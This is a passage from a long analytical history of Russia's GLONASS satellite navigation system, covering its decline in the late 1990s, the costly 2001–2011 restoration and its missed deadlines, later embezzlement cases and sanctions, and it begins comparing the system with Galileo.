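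A worse failure came on 22 August 1999, when the clock on one of the new satellites broke down. The satellite went on broadcasting as healthy for about 24 hours, by which time the distance error had passed six kilometres. About two hours before taking it out of use, controllers sent it new clock data that changed the distance by only five metres, as if they had not noticed the fault. With a full constellation, a receiver can often detect a bad satellite because its signal is inconsistent with the others, but a receiver with only four satellites in view has no spare measurement to check against.

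The same controllers could be persistent with satellites that seemed to be finished. One had stopped transmitting in November 1997, and most outside observers thought it was dead. In April 1999 Cook and Accad picked up valid signals from it again. Controllers watched it for more than two months before declaring it healthy on 8 July, and it fell silent on 24 August. Another satellite, which appeared to have power problems, shut down for six weeks every half-year, when its orbit took it through the Earth's shadow, and controllers brought it back each time until March 1999. They also switched on the constellation's one spare, which had been in orbit since December 1995. In the year to September 1999 GLONASS gained five usable satellites, counting new, spare and revived ones, but lost eight.

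Cook and Accad could not explain why people who worked so hard to revive dead satellites neglected the working ones. Updates had rarely been late before 1995, when GLONASS had about as many satellites as in 1999, so the size of the constellation was not the reason. They guessed that some local problem had distracted staff at the control centre in February 1998. A loss of staff would fit the evidence, especially as late updates were most common in summer, when people go on holiday, but Cook and Accad had no information about staffing. Whatever the cause, the ground part of the system was deteriorating along with the satellites, which a count of satellites in orbit does not show.

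### Why the decree of 1999 did not stop the fall

By late 1998 the Russian leadership knew that GLONASS was in trouble. On 4 November President Yeltsin ordered a plan for its "unconditional maintenance and development". On 9 December the lower house of parliament passed a resolution on keeping the system running, and the Proton rocket launched three weeks later. Yeltsin's decree of 18 February 1999 committed the government to preserve and develop GLONASS unconditionally. In March the government issued a plan of immediate measures and divided responsibilities among ministries.

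The decree's commitment to GLONASS was unconditional, but the plan Lebedev describes made the funding conditional. Officials were to work out a programme for the next three years, provided that its measures were "fiscally responsible". The ministries that wanted GLONASS were to share the cost, and the government would look for money outside the budget, including from abroad. It offered GLONASS as the basis for an international navigation system, hoping to attract foreign investors. Russia also repeated its intention to keep the system going for at least 15 years, "subject to sufficient guaranteed special financing".

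The expected foreign funding for GLONASS did not arrive. Karnozov reports that Russia began talks with China in 2000 about sharing the system in return for help improving it, but the two countries could not agree on terms.

According to Zak, the decree made the civilian space agency a second customer of GLONASS alongside the Defence Ministry. This gave the system a formal civilian purpose within the Russian state and, in principle, a second source of funds. But Inside GNSS learned from Russian sources that getting the money through the civilian agency remained difficult for several years. The change helped GLONASS little while neither customer could pay for regular launches.

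The plan also set a modest target of 15 to 18 satellites by the end of 2001, enough to give positions within 100 metres over 90 per cent of the Earth's surface. Lebedev said that this would take four launches of three satellites each. Russia made two, in October 2000 and December 2001. Even four launches would barely have met the target, because every satellite from before 1996 had gone by the end of 2001. The 12 new satellites would have joined only the three from December 1998, for a total of 15. That was the minimum, so the plan left little room for delay and could not absorb a failed launch.

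GLONASS reached its lowest point because only half the planned launches took place. In the last days of 2001 it had six satellites in service and three more that had just reached orbit. That August, the government had approved a different kind of plan, a ten-year federal programme with its own budget.

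## The restoration of 2001 to 2011

On 20 August 2001 the Russian government approved a federal target programme called "Global Navigation System". Unlike Yeltsin's decree of 1999, it had its own deadlines and budget. When the programme ended in December 2011, GLONASS had 24 working satellites again, but Russia had missed nearly every intermediate deadline and spent about five times the planned sum.

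### Five subprogrammes and 23.6 billion roubles

The programme ran from 2002 to 2011. The space agency coordinated it, with the Defence Ministry in charge of anything that touched on security. The Russian Aviation and Space Agency lists five subprogrammes:

| Subprogramme | In charge |
|---|---|
| Running and developing GLONASS itself | Space agency, Defence Ministry |
| Designing and making civilian receivers | Agency for Control Systems |
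| Satellite navigation in transport | Transport Ministry |
| Precise surveying of Russia | Federal mapping service |
| Equipment for "special" state users | Defence Ministry |

Only the first of these paid for satellites and ground control. The other four were about getting people to use GLONASS.

The original deadlines are harder to establish. In 2002 Karnozov reported a plan for 10 to 12 satellites by early 2003, 18 to 20 in 2005 and eventually 24. *The Federal Russian Mission Oriented Program "GLONASS"*, an official 2006 presentation by Krasilshchikov, Klimov and colleagues, gives the "initial" targets as 18 by 2008 and 24 by 2010–11. The government adjusted the programme every year, so the later dates were probably a revision that officials had come to treat as the original. Inside GNSS reported that President Vladimir Putin also recalled an earlier deadline, telling ministers in December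 2005 that GLONASS should be ready "before 2008, as it was originally planned".

The planned budget was 23.6 billion roubles. Karnozov converts this to $760 million, which is right for the 2002 exchange rate of about 31 roubles to the dollar, though some accounts give $420 million. He writes that only 1.4 billion roubles would come directly from state budgets, but also that the state would pay 1.7 to 2 billion a year until 2006. These figures cannot both be right, and the 2002 budget alone set aside 1.65 billion. The decimal point in the 1.4 billion figure may be misplaced. A state share of 14 billion over ten years would fit the yearly sums far better, and it comes to about $450 million, close to the lower dollar figure. The rest was to come from outside the budget, mostly through the Transport Ministry. By 2006 Krasilshchikov and colleagues described the programme as funded directly from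 the federal budget.

### A satellite that lasted seven years

The GLONASS-M had a design life of seven years, compared with three for the first generation. Keeping 24 satellites in service therefore took about 3.4 new ones a year (24 ÷ 7) rather than eight. Russia could maintain the system with little more than one Proton launch a year instead of nearly three.

The designers at NPO PM had proposed the main changes in 1996, at the start of the lapse. Testoedov and colleagues, engineers at the company, attribute the satellites' longer life to wider use of foreign electronic components. The company also took over production from the factory in Omsk and drew on its experience with communications satellites. It added an onboard computer and kept the temperature around the atomic clocks to within one degree, which made the clocks about five times as stable. A second civilian signal further improved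 accuracy for anyone whose receiver could use it.

The first GLONASS-M to enter service flew in December 2003, alongside two satellites of the old type. Russia mixed the two types for three years, testing the new model in orbit while the old ones kept the system from shrinking. It moved each test satellite into trial service after six to twelve months.

The planners of 2001 saw the GLONASS-M as a stopgap. According to Karnozov, they intended to launch seven improved first-generation satellites, 11 GLONASS-Ms and 20 of a lighter successor, the GLONASS-K, which would last 10 to 12 years. A Soyuz rocket could carry two GLONASS-Ks, so one launch a year would sustain the 24-satellite constellation if each satellite lasted 12 years. The space agency expected the first GLONASS-K to fly in 2005 and weigh 750 kg. It flew in February 2011 and weighed 962 kg, over the 850 kg limit for launching in pairs.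 During the programme, Russia launched eight first-generation satellites, 36 GLONASS-Ms and only one GLONASS-K.

### Putin's deadline

For the first four years Russia made one launch a year, carrying three satellites each time. This raised the number of working satellites from seven in 2002 to 13 in late 2005. But first-generation satellites lasted only 4.4 years on average, so three new ones a year could sustain no more than about 13. Even if every new satellite had been a GLONASS-M that lasted exactly seven years, the number would have levelled off at 21.

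The restoration sped up after Putin's remark of December 2005. A presidential directive of 18 January 2006 called for 18 satellites by the end of 2007 and 24 by the end of 2009, with performance comparable to that of GPS and Galileo by 2010. Another directive, on 19 April, dealt with mass-producing receivers and developing a mass market. NPO PM raised its output to six satellites a year by assembling them at two workstations at once, and Russia planned two launches a year.

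The funding came a year later. Spending roughly doubled in 2007, though sources differ on the amount. Zak's *Deployment of the GLONASS constellation* gives a planned budget of 11.8 billion roubles, twice that of 2006 and half of what the government had meant to spend in ten years. Other reports put the 2007 figure at 9.9 billion, up from 4.7 billion in 2006. The difference may be money for later launches. In DefenceTalk's *Russia allocates 380 million for global navigation system in 2007* (2007), the space agency's head, Anatoly Perminov, cites $380 million for the year, or about 9.9 billion roubles, plus $69 million to secure the launches of 2008 and 2009, which brings the total to almost 11.8 billion roubles.

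On 12 September 2008, Putin, by then prime minister, signed an order for a much larger increase of 67 billion roubles ($2.6 billion), according to RIA Novosti's *Putin Orders Additional 2.6 Billion On Glonass Development* (2008). The addition, for 2008 to 2011, was nearly three times the programme's entire original budget.

### Promises and results

Throughout the decade, officials announced dates for the recovery. The table compares some of these dates with the number of satellites in service, using ESA's counts from January 2008 onwards.

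| Date of promise | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | System restored in three years | 13 satellites in late 2005 |
| 2002 | 18–20 satellites in 2005 | 13 in late 2005 |
| January 2006 | 18 by the end of 2007 | 12 in January 2008 |
| January 2006 | 24 by the end of 2009 | 15 in January 2010 |
| September 2008 | 22 by December 2009 | 15 in January 2010 |
| September 2008 | 24 by December 2010 | 22 in January 2011 |
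| September 2010 | 24 "within months" | 24 in December 2011 |

Yuri Koptev, then head of the space agency, made the first promise right after the December 2001 launch. *GLONASS Status and Progress* (Revnivykh, 2008) contains the two promises from September 2008, and GPS World's *GLONASS Forecast Bright and Plentiful* contains the last. Sergei Ivanov, the deputy prime minister responsible for the space industry, was more cautious when Putin signed the 2008 order, hoping for global coverage by 2012, which GLONASS achieved.

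The two years after Putin's directive were the most disappointing. Russia launched nine satellites between December 2006 and December 2007 but ended that period with about as many in service as in late 2005. Old satellites were failing as fast as new ones arrived. In September 2006, 12 of the 16 satellites in orbit were still first-generation. Controllers also took some out of service temporarily to rearrange the constellation.

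Official announcements tended to hide this because they often counted every satellite in orbit. On 27 November 2007 there were 17, but only ten were working, according to *GLONASS Status Update* by Urlichich, Stupak and colleagues. In May 2009 Ivanov spoke of a group of 20 satellites, although ESA had counted 16 in service that January and Russia had launched none since.

Progress was much faster from 2008, though a fault in one satellite could still delay launches. On 31 August 2009 a signal generator failed on a GLONASS-M already in orbit. The manufacturer took back three satellites that were awaiting launch, in case they had the same defect, and their launch slipped from October to the following March. Russia carried out only one GLONASS launch in 2009.

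A worse setback came on 5 December 2010, when a Proton took off from Baikonur with the three satellites meant to complete the system. Its upper stage carried too much fuel, so the rocket failed to reach the planned orbit and the satellites fell into the Pacific. Ivanov blamed a "childish error" in the formula for the amount of fuel, according to an article in the news magazine Ogoniok (2011) by Alexander Konovalov, the head of a Moscow defence think tank. Konovalov put the loss at 2.5 billion roubles. Perminov said the satellites were partly insured. Konovalov alleged that the insurer was an obscure company run by relatives of space agency managers, and Ivanov told the agency to insure at real market prices in future.

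Within hours, President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the prosecutor general and the head of the Kremlin's control department to find out whether officials had spent the GLONASS money effectively (The Moscow Times, *Probe Opened Into Glonass Spending*, 2010).

Replacing the three satellites took 11 months. Russia moved the next Proton launch forward from September to June 2011, but people in the industry doubted that the satellites would be ready by then. They were not, and the Proton flew on 4 November. Soyuz rockets carried two more GLONASS-Ms from Plesetsk, one in October and one in late November. Until that year every GLONASS satellite had been launched from Baikonur, so the Soyuz gave Russia a way to replace single satellites from its own territory.

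The system reached 24 working satellites on 8 December 2011, two years later than Putin had ordered but within the 2010–11 target that officials had described in 2006 as the original one.

### What the recovery cost

Accounts of the programme often give a total of 140.1 billion roubles, or $4.7 billion. Russian Aviation's *Roscosmos has received 330 billion rubles for GLONASS* (2011) gives a lower total of 116.9 billion roubles. This figure comes from a senior official at the space agency, via the newspaper Izvestiya, and is the better one to use. The larger total may include money from outside the federal budget, but no source explains the difference. The Moscow Times gave a third figure of $2 billion in December 2010, but that was only about 60 billion roubles and looks too low to match either total.

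Even the lower total, 116.9 billion roubles, is about five times the original 23.6 billion, but much of the increase was inflation. Russian consumer prices nearly tripled between the end of 2001 and the end of 2011, and the state spent most of the money in the last four years. In 2001 prices, the total comes to very roughly 50 to 55 billion. If the planners of 2001 did not allow for inflation, then in real terms the programme cost a little over twice what they expected.

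The programme also grew. According to Krasilshchikov and colleagues, the government's additions in 2006 included accuracy on a par with GPS, new production lines for receivers, pilot projects, and unclassified digital maps. Because the GLONASS-K arrived late, Russia had to build more than three times as many GLONASS-Ms as planned. The comparison with the first budget is therefore weaker evidence of waste than it seems, although there may well have been waste too.

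Satellites probably accounted for less than half of the spending. Konovalov put the price of three at 2.5 billion roubles, so all 36 GLONASS-Ms would have cost about 30 billion in 2010 prices, or a quarter of the total. If his figure excludes the rockets, and they cost as much as the satellites, the two together would account for about half. The rest went on development, ground stations, surveying and receivers.

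Some of that spending repaired ground control, the part of the system whose decay had been least visible. In 2005, errors in the satellites' broadcast positions averaged seven to eight metres, compared with about one metre for GPS. Revnivykh credits the first phase of work on ground control with a large improvement by 2008. By September 2010, the average error in the distance signal had fallen to about 1.8 metres, a fifth of what it had been three years earlier.

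In February 2012 Putin told ministers that GLONASS's accuracy had improved from 35 metres to 2.8 in five years and was now comparable with that of GPS. *GLONASS Is the Strategic Resource of Russia* (Danilyuk, Revnivykh and colleagues, 2013) quotes the speech with approval. Testoedov and colleagues give less favourable figures for their own satellites. They report that 95 per cent of positions were accurate to within 7 to 18 metres for the GLONASS-M, compared with 3 metres for the GPS satellites of the period. Putin's figure presumably rests on a less demanding test.

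### Finding users

The planners of 2001 expected more than seven million GLONASS receivers by 2011, with only 85,000 of them held by the state. They also expected profits of 16 billion roubles by 2015 if Russian companies could make competitive equipment.

The state itself hindered the growth of a receiver market. In *GLONASS/GPS/GALILEO technologies and equipment*, Valery Babakov of the receiver maker Navis lists the obstacles before 2008. Until 2007 Russian law restricted civilians from fixing positions more precisely than 30 metres, which made a good receiver pointless for many purposes. Most of the country lacked decent maps. Officials held back GPS-only equipment in regulated sectors on security grounds until GLONASS was complete, and state bodies bought too few receivers to establish a market.

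The government started with the users it could compel to adopt GLONASS. A policy of June 2005 required federal users to have GLONASS or combined GLONASS/GPS receivers for aircraft, transport and surveying from 2006. A presidential decree of May 2007 extended the requirement to government bodies and critical infrastructure, and recommended GLONASS to regional authorities and private companies.

The same decree made the civilian signals free and open to everyone, Russian or foreign, and gave civilians the legal right to use them at full accuracy. Accounts of the decree often say that Putin released the accurate military signal, but this seems to be a misunderstanding, because the official site, Glonass-iac.ru, still lists restricted signals on every generation of satellite since.

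Russian manufacturers began mass production of receivers in 2008, but their products struggled to compete with foreign ones. The first Russian-made GLONASS navigator for cars, the Glospace SGK-70 of 2007, was bulkier and more expensive than comparable GPS devices. Ivanov presented Putin with a receiver small enough for a dog's collar, which was good publicity but did not create a market. In 2009 Navis was preparing a chipset for GPS, GLONASS and Galileo at under $15, with a first batch of 500,000 planned for June 2010.

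In August 2010 Ivanov tried to put pressure on importers by calling for a 25 per cent duty, starting in January 2011, on devices that could receive GPS but not GLONASS. Vladimir Yevtushenkov, the main shareholder of the conglomerate Sistema, had asked Putin for an outright import ban. Some manufacturers said they might switch off satellite navigation in the devices they sold in Russia if adding GLONASS was too expensive.

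By 2011 the large foreign chip makers, including Qualcomm, Broadcom and ST-Ericsson, had added GLONASS to chips they sold worldwide. The threat of a duty may have sped this up, since Russia was a big market for phones. They also had a technical reason, because with 20 or more GLONASS satellites working, a phone among tall buildings was far more likely to have four satellites in view. The gain would have been much smaller in 2007, when about ten were working. The constellation probably had to recover before it could attract many users, and most of those users then got GLONASS in a foreign phone without asking for it.

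Cars offered a more captive market. In 2009 Perminov announced ERA-GLONASS, an emergency system modelled on the European eCall. After a crash, a unit in the car works out its position and sends it to the emergency services. Danilyuk and colleagues argue for the system on the grounds that 26,000 to 35,000 people died on Russian roads each year, 56 per cent of them before reaching hospital. They also mention its value to domestic receiver makers. Russia later made the equipment compulsory in new cars and set 2017 as the date for full coverage.

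### Priority, oil or better satellites

High oil prices could explain why the restoration sped up, but not why it began. The government approved the programme in August 2001, before the oil boom, when a barrel cost about $25. Inside GNSS reported in early 2006 that Putin was using most of the extra oil revenue to pay off foreign debt but had also increased military spending, which made funding for GLONASS steadier. The programme's budget doubled in 2007 and rose again in September 2008, when oil cost about $100 a barrel.

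By the end of 2008 the oil price had fallen to about $40 a barrel and Russia was in a deep recession. If GLONASS's funding had depended on oil alone, the government would probably have cut it then. In May 2009 Ivanov promised that the year's funding would remain "without any cuts or limitations", according to RIA Novosti's *Russia's Glonass system to get full state support* (2009). Russia launched six satellites successfully in 2010 and lost three more, so the money evidently kept coming. The government had saved part of its oil income, which helped, but it still had to choose GLONASS over other uses for the savings.

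Political priority explains that choice better, though priority alone had achieved little before. Yeltsin's 1999 decree was as emphatic as any Putin signed, but only two launches followed in the next three years. From 2006 a president's deadline came with a growing budget, and a senior minister had to explain in public why the satellites were late. The deadlines were unrealistic, but missing them led to more money and launches, whereas a missed target in 1999 had no such effect.

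Russia's high launch rate would, in theory, have been enough to fill the constellation by December 2011 even without the GLONASS-M's longer life. Russia put 26 GLONASS-Ms into the right orbit between October 2007 and the end of November 2011. If they had lasted only 4.4 years, like the first generation, all 26 would still have been within their working lives that December.

Russia launched no GLONASS satellites for the next 17 months, until 26 April 2013. If satellites had still lasted only 4.4 years, nine of the 26 would have failed by then, leaving 17, too few for continuous service even over Russia. Instead, the Defence Ministry reported 23 working satellites that month, with three more in reserve, so the gap in launches did little harm.

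This time the state also budgeted for maintaining the constellation, whereas after 1995 it had treated a full constellation as a finished job. In the autumn of 2011, before the constellation was complete, it approved the outline of a successor programme for 2012 to 2020, with a budget of 330.5 billion roubles. The space agency had first asked for 462 billion and, at the Finance Ministry's request, had also drawn up a version for 249.4 billion. Spending was to stay at its existing level of 19.3 billion a year for at least the first three years.

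## Failed launches, foreign parts and ageing satellites since 2011

The restoration has lasted. Military Periscope's *Global Navigation Satellite System (GLONASS)* lists 24 working satellites in early 2026, plus four spares. But Russia has added new satellites no faster since 2011 than it did during the lapse. The constellation is full because its satellites work for much longer than the manufacturer guarantees. They last that long partly because of foreign electronics, which Russia has struggled to buy since 2014.

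### The embezzlement cases

In March 2012, three months after the constellation was complete, the head of the space agency, Vladimir Popovkin, publicly accused Russian Space Systems, the company in charge of the GLONASS project, of squandering billions of roubles. The company's deputy head accused Popovkin of "legal nihilism" in return. In June the police raided the company's offices and said it had passed 565 million roubles to sham subcontractors, which the company denied.

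Police raised the alleged sum from 2 billion roubles on a Wednesday in November to 6.5 billion ($200 million) that Friday, according to The Moscow Times' *$200M 'Embezzled' Through Glonass Contractor*. A company spokesman said that the lower the rank of the person commenting, the scarier the sum would be, and resigned the next day. Yury Urlichich, who ran both the company and the GLONASS project, lost the project role that month and then left the company. Popovkin attributed Urlichich's departure to poor health, according to The Moscow Times' *Director of Glonass Contractor Resigns Due to 'Illness'* (2012).

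The case that reached a verdict was much smaller. In December 2017 a Moscow court sentenced four managers from Russian Space Systems and a supplier called Mercury to between four and six years in prison. They had embezzled nearly 400 million roubles, about 6 per cent of what the police had alleged, through contracts for GLONASS-M parts. A higher court upheld the sentences the following April, according to Russian Aviation's *Moscow City Court upholds sentence against former top managers* (2018). The real loss may have been larger, since courts convict only on what prosecutors can prove, but little public evidence ever supported the police's figure.

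A second case involved the reconstruction of part of a space research institute in Korolev, near Moscow, for which the GLONASS programme set aside 1.05 billion roubles in 2010. The Investigative Committee of Russia put the damage from fraud and abuse of office there at 114 million roubles, about a ninth of the money. Three managers went to prison for three to five years.

The two cases total a little over 500 million roubles. Konovalov estimated that the crash of three satellites into the Pacific in December 2010 cost five times as much.

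### The crash of July 2013

On 2 July 2013 Russia lost three more satellites, all GLONASS-Ms, when a Proton rocket crashed at Baikonur. The rocket veered from side to side as soon as it left the pad and hit the ground nose first about half a minute later. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the space industry, said that the system had enough redundancy to carry on as normal. He was right. Zak reports that 24 satellites were in routine service the following March, with three in reserve.

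Every GLONASS satellite since then has flown alone on a Soyuz from Plesetsk, and all 21 of those launches have succeeded. Russia would now lose one satellite in a failed launch instead of three, but refilling the constellation takes three times as many rockets.

Plesetsk has the advantage of being in Russia, but an enemy can now reach it. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz rocket delivers fresh GLONASS navsat* (2026) describes reports of drones heading towards the site in the two days before a GLONASS launch on 24 August 2026. If Plesetsk was the target, this was the third reported attempt in eight months to hit it while a fuelled rocket stood on the pad. Local officials said air defences had stopped the attack, and the launch went ahead.

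### More money, fewer satellites

The government continued to support GLONASS after the scandal and the crash. Russian Aviation gives the budget for 2012 to 2020 as 326 billion roubles, close to the amount outlined in 2011. That is about 36 billion a year, compared with an average of 12 billion a year during the restoration. *GLONASS Current Status, Modernization and Use*, an official briefing from the middle of the 2012 to 2020 budget period, describes sustaining the system as the government's function. Nobody had clearly taken on that duty after 1995.

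Yet Russia launched only 16 satellites in those nine years, including the three lost in 2013, after launching 45 in the previous ten. It needed fewer because the constellation was already full. The government may also have spent less than it budgeted, and inflation accounts for some of the increase. The fall of the rouble also made the satellites' many imported parts more expensive. In 2012 the Moscow Times valued a budget of just over 300 billion roubles at $10 billion, but by 2018, 326 billion roubles was worth only $5.6 billion. It is unclear how much Russia has spent on GLONASS since 2020.

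### Foreign electronics and the GLONASS-K

Satellites at GLONASS's altitude fly through belts of charged particles that slowly damage ordinary chips, so they need radiation-resistant electronics. The United States controls exports of these electronics much as it controls exports of weapons.

The GLONASS-K relied heavily on such parts. It is the first GLONASS satellite whose equipment works in a vacuum, without the sealed container that made earlier models heavy, and its design life is ten years, three more than the GLONASS-M's. Andrei Tyulin, a Russian space executive, told Izvestiya in May 2015 that foreign components made up as much as 90 per cent of its electronics. He added that the first GLONASS satellites, built under a similar embargo, had been inferior and short-lived. Testoedov and his colleagues had already credited foreign components with the longer life of the GLONASS-M, so Russia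 had extended the life of its system by depending more on other countries.

Western sanctions over Ukraine cut into this supply from 2014, some years before chip sanctions became a problem for national AI programmes. The manufacturer had planned to build only two GLONASS-Ks, as prototypes, before moving on to the GLONASS-K2, a heavier model with more signals and better clocks. In December 2014 Testoedov told GPS World that, because of sanctions, the company would build nine more of the first type, now often called the K1, while it redesigned the K2 around parts it could get. By May 2015 the company planned to have at least eleven more K1s in orbit by 2020 and expected the first K2 to fly in 2018.

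Russia launched one K1 between 2015 and the end of 2020. The first K2 flew in August 2023, five years late, and was still not among the 24 satellites in regular service in January 2025.

A stockpile of older satellites filled the gap. Production of the GLONASS-M had stopped by early 2016, but nine finished ones were in storage. Russia launched them one at a time, beginning that February, with one or two launches a year until 2020. Seven remained in November 2016 and one in February 2021. Only 23 satellites were working at that point, yet Russia launched no GLONASS satellites in 2021 and kept the last GLONASS-M on the ground until November 2022. Ivan Revnivykh's *GLONASS Status and Prospects of Development* (2021), a Roscosmos presentation, still shows 23 in service in September 2021. Russia probably held back the last GLONASS-M because it had hardly any other satellites ready to launch.

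In February 2021 Rogozin, by then the head of Roscosmos, reportedly promised Putin that GLONASS satellites would contain no foreign components by 2025. It is unclear whether Russia kept that promise. In June 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, a later head of Roscosmos, claimed "absolute sovereignty" in navigation on the grounds that Russia, the United States and China had fully deployed constellations. Interfax does not quote him on where the satellites' parts came from.

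Bakanov's claim is fair if sovereignty means being able to operate the system. Russia controls the satellites and launches them from its own territory. Sanctions can't switch off satellites already in orbit and affect only their replacements. If satellites last ten years or more, a supply problem that began in 2014 can take until the mid-2020s to reduce the number in operation.

### Nine satellites in six years

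Russia launched nine GLONASS satellites from 1996 to 2001. It also launched nine from the start of 2021 to November 2026.

| | 1996–2001 | 2021–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites launched | 9 | 9 |
| New satellites a year | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average working life (years) | 4.4 | About 10 (GLONASS-M so far) |
| Working near the start | 24 | 23 |
| Working near the end | 6 | 24 |

Three of the recent nine came within eleven weeks, on 24 August, 18 September and 7 November 2026. Pavel Podvig, who tracks Russia's strategic forces, recorded the launches in *Launch of a Glonass-K navigation satellite from Plesetsk*, *Launch of a Glonass satellite* and *Glonass satellite in orbit*. He believes the first two satellites were GLONASS-Ks and does not give a model for the third.

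Russia launched six GLONASS satellites from 2021 to 2025, an average of 1.2 a year. At that rate, each satellite would have to last 20 years (24 ÷ 1.2) to keep 24 in service. Including the 2026 launches lowers the requirement to 16 years, still far above the design lives of seven and ten years.

Some satellites do last that long. Zak reports that one launched in December 2009 went out of service on 21 January 2025, after 15 years, though Roscosmos still listed it six days later. Four satellites from 2007 were still in service that month, according to Roscosmos' *GLONASS Status and Plans of Development* (2025).

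Russia put 33 GLONASS-M satellites into orbit between 2003 and 2011. The University of New Brunswick's *GLONASS Constellation Status* (2018), compiled by Langley, shows that 12 of them were withdrawn in less than seven years. All six launched in 2008 had been withdrawn by July 2016, but four of the six launched in 2007 lasted more than 17 years. Combining that list with the one from Roscosmos gives an average life of roughly ten years as of January 2025, when ten of the satellites were still in service.

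If Russia launched 1.5 satellites a year and each lasted ten years, it could keep about 15 in service in the long run. It has 24 because it launched so many between 2007 and 2011, and enough of those have lasted a very long time. One benefit of the uneven lifetimes is that satellites have failed a few at a time, whereas those launched in 1994 and 1995 wore out almost together.

Meanwhile, the average age of the 24 satellites in service rose from a little over seven years in July 2018 to about ten and a half in January 2025. UNSW's *GLONASS the decade of transition to CDMA signals* (2023) counts 14 of the 21 GLONASS-Ms in orbit as past their guaranteed life and takes this as proof of their reliability. Russia launched only 12 GLONASS satellites in the seven years to early December 2026. Even if all 12 are in service, the other half of the constellation must be past its design life.

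Old satellites can also count as working when they are partly broken. By 2018, two of the 24 satellites had a fault in their second signal, which good receivers use to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. Both satellites were still on the Roscosmos list in January 2025.

### How accurate GLONASS is now

In September 2026 Bakanov said that GLONASS's accuracy would improve from 8 metres to 2.8 metres in 2027 (Dexter, 2026, *Российская спутниковая навигация станет почти в три раза точнее*). Putin had told ministers in February 2012 that it was already 2.8 metres. At the end of 2020 Rogozin said it was 2.5 metres and promised 1.3. Military Periscope lists it as 5.6 metres for early 2026.

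Officials have probably been quoting different measures, since the system is unlikely to have become three times less accurate after 2020. They may have given the average error on one occasion and the error that 95 per cent of positions stay within on another. Bakanov's 8 metres fits the 7 to 18 metres that Testoedov and colleagues gave for the GLONASS-M in 2013, against 3 metres for GPS. If Bakanov was using the same 95 per cent measure as Testoedov and colleagues, GLONASS in 2027 would be roughly as accurate as GPS was in 2013. None of the officials' figures comes with a matching one for today's GPS, Galileo or BeiDou, so they do not show how large the gap is now.

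Better clocks are one reason to expect an improvement. Roscosmos says the GLONASS-K's clocks are stable to one part in ten trillion at worst, and the K2's are ten times better. After a day without correction, errors of that size would make the measured distance wrong by 2.6 metres for a K and 26 centimetres for a K2. But a receiver uses whichever satellites are overhead, and 21 of the 26 in orbit in January 2025 were older GLONASS-Ms. Russia cannot replace most of those by the end of 2027 at anything like its present launch rate. More frequent corrections from the ground would help the old satellites too, and meeting the target probably depends on those corrections.

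Roscosmos also advertises a service that sends users precise corrections over the internet and is accurate to within 10 centimetres. The 10-centimetre figure came from using GLONASS and GPS satellites together.

### The chances of a second lapse

Russia had 24 satellites in the constellation in January 2025, and Roscosmos reported that service was available worldwide 99.91 per cent of the time. In July 2018, there had been good reason to predict another decline. Thirteen of the 24 satellites in the constellation at that time were already more than seven years old, and four more would pass that age within months. A forecaster who knew every launch to come, and assumed that each satellite would fail at the end of its design life, would have predicted ten satellites for January 2025.

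Forecasts based on design life have a bad record, but the constellation is still not safe. If Russia stopped launching now and every satellite worked for 15 years, 17 of those listed in January 2025 or launched since would be left at the end of 2029, one too few for continuous service over Russia. If they worked for ten years, 11 would be left. A three-year halt in launches could therefore do damage on the scale of the late 1990s.

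There is no sign of a halt. The three launches of 2026 suggest that the shortage of satellites has eased. So does TASS's *Four GLONASS navigation satellites ready for launch*, in which Bakanov's predecessor, Yury Borisov, said that four finished satellites were waiting to replace any losses. Three launches a year would maintain 24 satellites if each lasted eight years. Some earlier gaps were also harmless. According to Zak, Russia postponed a launch planned for 2012 because the satellites in orbit were doing better than expected and none needed replacing.

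The system also has far more users than it had in the 1990s. UNSW puts annual shipments of receivers in Russia at more than 25 million. Roscosmos counts almost 12 million vehicles with the ERA-GLONASS emergency unit, and a toll system for lorries that uses satellite positions has raised about 311 billion roubles for roads. Nearly all such equipment can also use GPS, which would limit the effect of a lapse on these users. The armed forces have more to lose, and Russia has been at war since 2022 with Ukraine, which has Western support, so it has added reason to maintain the system.

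Official plans are a poor guide to how many satellites Russia will launch. At the end of 2019 Testoedov said the state planned 27 new satellites by 2025, but Russia launched eight from 2020 to 2025. Roscosmos now intends to launch six GLONASS-Ks by the end of 2026 and 14 K2s by 2030. This fits the aim, reported in Aviation Week's *Russia To Renew GLONASS Satellite Fleet By 2030*, of modernising the whole constellation this decade. The plan required 20 satellites in six years. Russia has launched five in the first two years, so it would need to launch almost four a year from 2027.

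Roscosmos plans to use much smaller 550 kg satellites from 2030, so that one Soyuz can carry three. It also has a design for a constellation of 240 satellites in low orbit, each lasting five years. Maintaining that constellation would require 48 new satellites a year, but Roscosmos has so far committed only to two demonstration models by 2030.

The biggest unknown is how long the new K2 satellites will last, since none has been in orbit for much more than three years. Three launches a year could sustain 30 satellites if the K2 lasts its full ten years with Russian electronics, but only 13 if it lasts as long as the first generation did.

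## Europe, China and India: three other national navigation systems

Russia let GLONASS decay while its economy was in crisis, so the lapse may have been peculiar to that time and place. Three other systems help to test this. The European Commission proposed one in 1994, the same year China began work on BeiDou, and India launched the first satellite of its regional system, NavIC, in 2013. None of these governments was as short of money as Russia was in the late 1990s. Even so, only China met its main deadline. The EU's system, Galileo, nearly failed before it had any working satellites, and NavIC could not give positions for almost nine months of 2026.

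### Galileo's missing investors

Europe wanted Galileo partly to have its own navigation system, but the European Commission also expected it to make money. In November 2000 the Commission put the cost at €3.3 billion, planned to have the satellites in orbit by the end of 2007 and forecast that Galileo would need no subsidies from that year on. In March 2002 EU governments agreed that the EU budget would cover at most a third of the deployment cost and private companies at least two thirds. The companies would then run Galileo under a concession, a contract that let them charge for some of its services. In *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009), the European Court of Auditors explained why this plan failed.

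The main obstacle to private financing was that GPS was free. Galileo's basic signal would be free too, so the companies would have to earn money from extras, such as encrypted signals for customers who wanted more accuracy. About a third of the expected income depended on a restricted service for the emergency services, security forces and military, and another third on laws to promote satellite navigation. Even the privately financed version of Galileo therefore relied on governments, as customers or lawmakers, for about two thirds of its expected income.

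The companies would also have been responsible for satellites that the European Space Agency (ESA) had designed, with a new type of atomic clock that nobody had tested in space. There was no ready legal or insurance model for deciding who should pay if a navigation failure hurt someone.

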